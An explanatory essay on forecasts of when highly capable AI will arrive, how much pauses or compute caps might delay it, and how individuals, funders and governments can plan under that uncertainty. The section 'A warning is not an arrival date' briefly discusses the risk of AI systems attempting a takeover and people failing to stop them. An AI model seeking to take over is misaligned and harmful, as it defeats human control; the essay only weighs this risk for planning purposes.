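Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from earlier in 2026, gives Kokotajlo's full probability distribution at that time for when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he saw only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In the November update, which replaces this forecast, he and his colleagues give chances of between 35% and 65% that such AI will arrive before 2028.

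Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The two events are similar but not identical, since a machine could do ordinary remote jobs without surpassing the best experts. Forethought notes that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's dates moved later while Erdil's moved earlier. Kokotajlo then moved his dates earlier.

Forecasters disagree partly about whether automated researchers could keep speeding up progress without many more computers. Kokotajlo's early dates require research to speed up soon after AI takes it over. Erdil has argued that experiments need too much computing power for this, and that AI still lacks many abilities that people use at work. Davidson considers METR's findings good evidence that AI will automate its own research soon, but weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. For example,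 some new methods may work only in larger models, so researchers would have to wait for larger computers to find them.

They also differ over how well performance on tests carries over to ordinary jobs. The next table uses Naam's two estimates for September 2026 to show how much this could matter. It gives the date when AI would complete 2,000-hour tasks 80% of the time, starting from each estimate. The slower doubling times are only illustrations.

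| Doubling time | Starting from 26.7 hours (METR's chart) | Starting from 12 minutes (work at OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2028 | August 2030 |
| 7 months | April 2030 | June 2034 |
| 12 months | November 2032 | December 2039 |

Every case assumes steady exponential progress, but the dates still span eleven years because the cases differ in AI's current level and rate of growth. A forecaster who chooses the case in the bottom right corner, and expects further delay before employers can automate whole jobs, comes close to Erdil's 2045 without doubting that AI will keep improving.

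### How much could a pause change the date?

All of these dates also depend on what people decide. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, and its results go into the model when training starts.

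Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve AI, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Such a wait has a larger effect than a one-time delay because it interrupts the feedback loop with each new model.

| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
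| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the same model to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

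Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift computing power from improving AI to serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve AI. They roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

These figures come from the same group's modelling, which had just failed to predict the speed-up at Anthropic, so they are better for comparing measures than for estimating exact delays. If research depends more on computing power than the group assumed, a cap would work better than estimated, and AI would arrive later even without one.

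### A warning is not an arrival date

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, gave a series of talks in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia quoted him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Mowshowitz, he said in a podcast that month that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved.

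Christiano was judging the risk of a takeover within three years, which does not give a median date for human-level AI or superintelligence. A takeover requires that AI be capable of it and attempt it, and that people fail to stop it. The chance of a takeover by late 2029 therefore cannot be higher than the chance that sufficiently capable AI exists by then. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and thinks such AI would take over half the time must put the chance of its arrival by then at 60%. Someone who thinks it would nearly always take over could give the same 30% risk while expecting such AI to probably arrive later. Three years without a takeover would not show that capable AI had not arrived, since people might have built it and kept it under control.

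## How far ahead should one plan when the date is uncertain?

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of highly capable AI range from 2027 to well past 2045. People choosing a degree, dividing a grant budget or ordering a power station cannot wait for the forecasters to agree. They can still plan, because they mainly need to know how likely each choice is to bring benefits in time.

### The case for a wide range of years

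In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who favors a moratorium on superintelligence, argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than expect an early or a late arrival. Well-informed people from different fields have studied the evidence and named dates decades apart. Anyone who settles on a narrow range must think the others are very unlikely to be right, although in a disagreement between equals the others are right half the time. Many individual forecasters also give ranges that span decades.

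Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2126. He is forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because any work meant to influence how the arrival of AI turns out must be done before then.

Ord gave the same median in July 2026 to Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He pointed out that part of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and switching existing chip production to AI, which cannot continue indefinitely. He also thinks that most work does not suit training on checkable answers. For example, an AI trained that way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafes before it learned to run a profitable one.

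Disagreement justifies a wide range only if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. One reader of the Forethought essay on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and wrote that deferring to other experts would barely change these estimates. New evidence can also favor one side. Ord gave his figures before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes his probabilities for early dates look low. The report is weaker evidence against his probabilities for late dates, because the speed-up might not last.

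Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 to show why planning for the most likely date is a mistake. Kokotajlo gave AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but a plan that works only if AI arrives then would have a 65% chance of failing. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier.

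### What a late payoff is worth

Suppose a project takes T years to pay off and is worth V if it does so before the singularity, but nothing afterwards. Let S(T) be the chance that the singularity has not arrived by then. The project's expected value is

V × S(T)

Ord applied this to writing a book. After finishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, he thought there was no time to write another. A book needs about five years to have an effect, including planning, getting a contract, writing, publication and at least a year for readers to respond. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at only 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of its value. With the forum reader's probabilities, it would keep about half.

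Even a loss of half is small compared with the differences between projects. Ord told Wiblin that a slow project can easily make up for the loss if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of a quick one. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for AI. If AI arrives first, the person will regret the wasted years, but Ord points out that feeling like a "chump" does not make the original decision wrong.

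The formula is too pessimistic for anything that keeps some value after the singularity. If V′ is its value in that case, the expected value becomes

V × S(T) + V′ × (1 − S(T))

With a 1 in 5 chance of arrival, a project that would keep half its value is worth 90% of V, and one whose value would triple is worth 140% of V. Company shares might belong to the second group if machines do most of the work and their owners receive most of the income. By contrast, a method for controlling superintelligence is worth little unless researchers finish it before they need it.

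The date that matters also differs between plans. Another forum reader objected that Ord's threshold is vague and that people may argue for years about whether AI has passed it. Ord replied that a precise threshold, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, would make the forecast depend on how hard the last few jobs are, and that their difficulty hardly matters for most plans. Someone planning a career needs to know when AI can replace people in that particular job. Ord thinks even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant new graduate, without the experience and relationships that senior work requires. He estimates that gaining them would take six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

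### Why uncertainty lengthens the horizon

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If it stays at h, and the risk accumulates continuously like compound interest, then S(T) = e^(−hT). (With continuous compounding, a rate of 20% means an 18% chance within the first year.)

Suppose a planner thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. Using the average, 10.5%, gives the wrong answer, as the last two columns show.

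| Years from now | No arrival if the rate is 20% | No arrival if the rate is 1% | No arrival with equal odds of each | No arrival if the rate is certainly 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 37% | 95% | 66% | 59% |
| 10 | 14% | 90% | 52% | 35% |
| 20 | 2% | 82% | 42% | 12% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 67% | 34% | 1.5% |

A planner who is unsure of the rate should give a project whose benefits arrive in twenty years more than three times as much weight as a planner who is sure of the average rate. If the rate is 20%, the project is almost certainly lost, and raising the rate to 40% would hardly make its prospects worse. If the rate is 1%, the project is fairly safe, so nearly all its expected value comes from the case where AI takes a long time to arrive.

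The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) considers projects such as slowing climate change, whose benefits arrive over centuries. To compare a future benefit with a present cost, economists discount the benefit, shrinking it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Nobody knows what rate will be appropriate a century from now. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, then $100 in a hundred years is worth either $37 or 9 cents today, for an average of about $18. If the rate were certain to be 4%, the midpoint of the two, the same $100 would be worth less than $2 today.

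Weitzman averages the discount factors (the fractions of value that remain) instead of the rates. The equivalent single rate then falls over time toward the lowest of the possible rates. Survival probabilities shrink in the same way as discount factors, so his proof also covers hazard rates. In the example above, the effective hazard rate starts at 10.5% a year and falls to 6.3% after five years, 3.5% after ten and 1.4% after twenty.

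This decline reflects what people would learn by waiting. If ten years pass without a singularity, the chance that the rate is 1% rises from 50% to 87%. The low rate matters even if it seems unlikely at first. A planner who gives it only a 10% chance should expect about a 10% chance of no singularity within twenty years. If the rate were known to equal the average rate under those odds, that chance would be less than 3%.

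The result depends on each possible rate staying roughly constant. If progress in AI makes arrival more likely every year, a long wait is less likely than the table shows. Ord's distribution combines both effects. His figures imply an average hazard rate of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6% for the next two, 7% from then until 2038, and less than 2% over the rest of his 100-year range. He expects the danger of running out of time to grow over the next decade, but if AI has not arrived by then, he expects it to be hard to build.

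### Should planners lean toward an early arrival?

For people who want to influence how AI turns out, the probability of each arrival date is only part of the decision, because their work might achieve more if AI arrives at some dates than at others. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two simple models to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that.

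He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. One more researcher then adds ten times as much to a team of ten as to a team of a hundred. In his first model, the value of early-arrival work relative to late-arrival work is the product of three ratios. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated them, and he used the medians:

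- Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
- Work on the early case was 1.5 times as well aimed, because people can see the near future more clearly.
- The late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work, so each unit of work on the early problem counts ten times as much.

The product is 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival is much less likely. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later, which favors work aimed at late arrival. The ratio in that model is 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and that both kinds of work deserved attention.

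Either model could have given a very different answer. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates for each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The inputs have also changed since 2015, because forecasters now consider early arrival much more likely and far more people work on AI safety. His more durable argument is that only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, whereas later researchers can still prepare for a late one.

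A year earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* had examined what kinds of work people should do first. He called the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". A researcher who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have solved it anyway, so Ord thought early research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But work that makes later work more effective is best done early. Training is more useful to someone with a whole career ahead, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of other people's work. Some research also has to proceed in stages, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

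Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on training, growth and choosing the right course, and doing more of the direct research afterwards. Surveys at the time put a 50% chance on human-level AI arriving within 25 to 35 years. That decade has now passed and many forecasters have brought their dates forward, so his reasoning supports direct work more strongly in 2026 than it did in 2014.

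Whether to let resources grow before spending them depends on how their growth rate compares with the hazard rate. If a movement or fund grows 10% a year and the hazard rate is known to be 10.5%, waiting brings no gain because the risk of being too late cancels the growth. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, the expected resources available before the singularity are 1.4 times today's after ten years and three times after twenty. But if the rate is in fact 20%, waiting twenty years leaves only 14% of the original expected value. A planner who cares about an early singularity should therefore not save everything.

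For people trying to influence AI, the world may also change before a slow plan matures. Ord notes that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips. High unemployment could make strict regulation popular. He therefore advises against plans that depend closely on today's companies and politicians, and against giving up principles to please them. However, the forum reader who expected AI early argued that work designed for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true.

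Preparing very publicly for one early date can damage the credibility of warnings about AI. Ord expects that when 2027 ends without the events in *AI 2027*, many people will dismiss the warnings behind it, even though *AI 2027* was not meant as a precise prediction. Cotton-Barratt had the same worry about too much work on the early case. Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters consider an arrival before 2030 possible and one before 2040 probable. This is less memorable than a single year, but it will still be defensible in 2031 even if nothing has arrived by then.

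People trying to make AI safer have a special reason to lean toward early dates, because each of them matters more when few others are working on the problem. That reason does not apply to a student choosing a course. For most personal and public decisions, an early arrival deserves extra weight only to the extent that being unprepared for it would be especially harmful.

### A degree and retirement savings

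Suppose a student could spend four years on a degree that would raise her pay for the next forty, and that AI would wipe out the raise as soon as it arrived. If she knows the hazard rate is 10.5%, she can expect about six years of higher pay. If the rate is equally likely to be 20% or 1%, she can expect about 17 years, the average of about 2 years at the high rate and 32 at the low one. If fees and lost wages cost as much as ten years of the extra pay, the degree is a bad investment in the first case and a good one in the second.

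It is still a gamble, because she would recover only about a fifth of the cost at the high rate. She can limit the loss by choosing a cheaper course, borrowing less, or picking a program that gives a useful qualification after two years. Skills that many employers need are a sound choice whether AI comes early or late. A narrow specialty that takes ten years of training is much riskier, unless the law or customers are likely to keep requiring a human for the job.

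She should watch the job market more closely than announcements of new AI models. She has reason to change course if employers in her field stop asking for the degree, or if they cut entry-level hiring for two years in a row while their output grows. If they keep hiring graduates as AI improves, she has reason to continue into more advanced training.

Elon Musk recommends planning for a single outcome. Fortune (2026) reports that he told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter". He expects AI and robots to end scarcity. Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, is also optimistic about AI but rejects this advice. She says she has bet on the American economy through an index fund. Musk's advice works only if AI creates abundance within that time and retired people receive a share of it without owning anything. The second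 condition depends on politics, and no forecast of AI progress covers it.

Savings are most worth keeping when they would protect the saver from poverty in retirement. At a return of 3.5% a year after inflation, $100 grows to about $200 in twenty years. If there is only a 42% chance that the saver will need the money, as in the equal-odds example, the expected useful amount is $84, less than the $100 given up today. But money matters more to someone with little of it. If an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to a poor retiree as it is to the saver now, the expected benefit is equivalent to $252 today.

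It therefore makes sense to save enough for food, housing and medical care in old age whether AI arrives early or late. Saving for luxuries is harder to justify for someone who expects AI early. The calculation also assumes that savings become useless if AI arrives, but a broad mix of shares might become more valuable, so someone who holds one is partly protected in both cases. The right time to stop saving for necessities is when people who own little already receive a secure income, and a new AI model, however capable, is not evidence that they do.

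### A foundation dividing its grants

A foundation can hedge more fully than a person, because it can pay different people to prepare for different dates. Ord told Wiblin that individuals should usually specialize. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. Whoever oversees the portfolio then has to check that somebody is preparing for each plausible date.

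How a funder should divide its money depends on what others have already committed as well as on the probabilities. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and gives early arrival a 20% chance. Other funders have committed $10 million to the early case and $100 million to the late one. If the two problems are equally hard and important, work on one does not help with the other, and returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the best division of everyone's money is 20% to 80%. The early case should then receive $42 million of the $210 million total, so the foundation should give it $32 million, rather than the $20 million it would give if it split its own money by probability. If the other funders had instead committed $100 million to the early case and $10 million to the late one, the foundation should give the early case nothing.

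Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* compares cases where AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It recommends that experienced researchers who can start at once focus on early arrival. Funders aiming to prevent an AI takeover should, it suggests, focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well within a year or two, when new organizations still need time to hire and train people. For work on making the future better if no takeover happens, the paper tentatively favors dates around 2045. These recommendations rest on rough estimates, and the paper says the cases might have been ranked differently on another day.

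Grants for detailed safety plans that use existing methods are most valuable if AI arrives soon. Programs for high-school students, support for junior political candidates, and the development of a safety research community in China need more time. Researchers, money and good advisers that can be moved from one problem to another are useful whether AI arrives soon or late. In a 2014 paper, Ord identifies such flexible resources as the least harmed by nearsightedness.

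The foundation must also decide how quickly to spend its endowment. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can buy research or influence over AI development and invests the rest. The next table gives the paper's approximate best spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of capital per year.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
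|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is expected soon, but for more saving if it is expected late. Even the model's slowest spending rate was above the estimated 3% a year or less that funders were spending at the time. These rates should not guide a budget in 2026, because they depend on guesses about returns. The main case assumed that capital would at first grow 20% a year, but the month after the model was published, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it one of the foundations that had been named as important funders.

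Their model also supports keeping a reserve. If funders receive a clear warning and can spend 10% of their money in the last six months, the modeled chance of success is 36% higher than with no warning. With a full year's warning and 20% of the money left to spend, it is 56% higher. But funders cannot count on such a warning. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events are under way, when only the crudest responses are still possible.

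The foundation can make a reserve more useful by agreeing in advance when to release it. If independent evaluators find that AI is speeding up its own development at several companies, and that the speed-up is still growing six months later, the foundation could move money to projects that can finish within a year. If progress slows for a year or two while companies keep adding computing power, it could shift money toward training and new institutions. The choice of investments for the endowment also matters. Forethought notes that shares in the leading AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives early, and might crash in a long slowdown. A foundation that holds mostly such shares could therefore have the most money when it has the least time to spend it.

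### Pensions and power stations

Ord compares a government facing uncertain AI timelines to a town near a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say it will take ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, because it may have time to finish them. Ord expects ministers to mistake "we don't know" for permission to assume whichever date they prefer. He thinks most governments give too little weight to an early arrival.

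Some governments already include a hazard rate in their planning. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells British officials to discount future benefits by 3.5% a year. The rate combines 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 2% because future people will probably be richer, and 1% for the risk of a catastrophe that would upset the plan. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the rate falls for projects lasting more than 30 years, in line with Weitzman's argument. In the terms of reference for that review, HM Treasury asked whether the 1% for catastrophe was still correct.

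At a discount rate of 3.5%, a benefit of £1 in thirty years is worth 36 pence today. If officials raised the rate's catastrophe term from 1% to 10.5% and treated that figure as certain, the benefit would be worth less than 3 pence, and almost no long-lived project would pass. If the term were equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which also averages 10.5%, the benefit would be worth 18 pence. Uncertainty about AI could therefore halve the value of distant benefits without making long-term investment pointless. Even that reduction is too severe for many projects, because the calculation assumes that a singularity would destroy the benefit.

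Power stations show why the assumption often fails. A new nuclear plant can take ten years or more to build and then run for sixty. If AI arrives early, the plant could become more valuable, because data centers and factories may need far more electricity. It could also lose value if AI quickly leads to a cheaper source of energy. A government cannot tell which effect will be larger, but it can prepare sites, approve designs and strengthen the grid, which any kind of power station will need. It can also order plants in stages and meet the most immediate needs with ones that take two or three years to build.

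Signed contracts for electricity are a better reason to speed up construction than forecasts of AI abilities, because companies can cancel a plan more cheaply than a contract. Officials should slow the later stages if data-center owners start to withdraw from those contracts, or if a competing source of energy becomes cheaper in commercial use. A laboratory result alone would not be enough reason to slow down, since somebody still has to build the new plants.

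Many state pensions depend on taxes on wages, so the greatest danger to pensions is that a country's income shifts away from wages. If AI replaces workers, the economy could grow while this revenue falls. If AI arrives late, the number of retired people per worker will keep rising in most rich countries, and pension systems will need the same repairs as before. A government that cancels those repairs because it expects AI to make everyone rich is applying Musk's advice to the whole population. Funding pensions from a wider range of taxes, including taxes on profits, helps in both cases.

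Workers' share of income is a useful sign here. If it fell as much in two or three years as it did over 25 years in the United States, that would be a clear break from the past and a reason to move taxes away from wages quickly. A rise in long-term interest rates would be a weaker sign, because government borrowing can also cause it.

How early a government must act depends on how long its response takes. A government can change a tax rate within a year, so it can reasonably wait for the statistics. A system to pay an income to millions of people who suddenly lose their jobs might take three years to design, pass into law and test. If the statistics give only one year's warning, that work has to begin two years before any sign that people will need the system.
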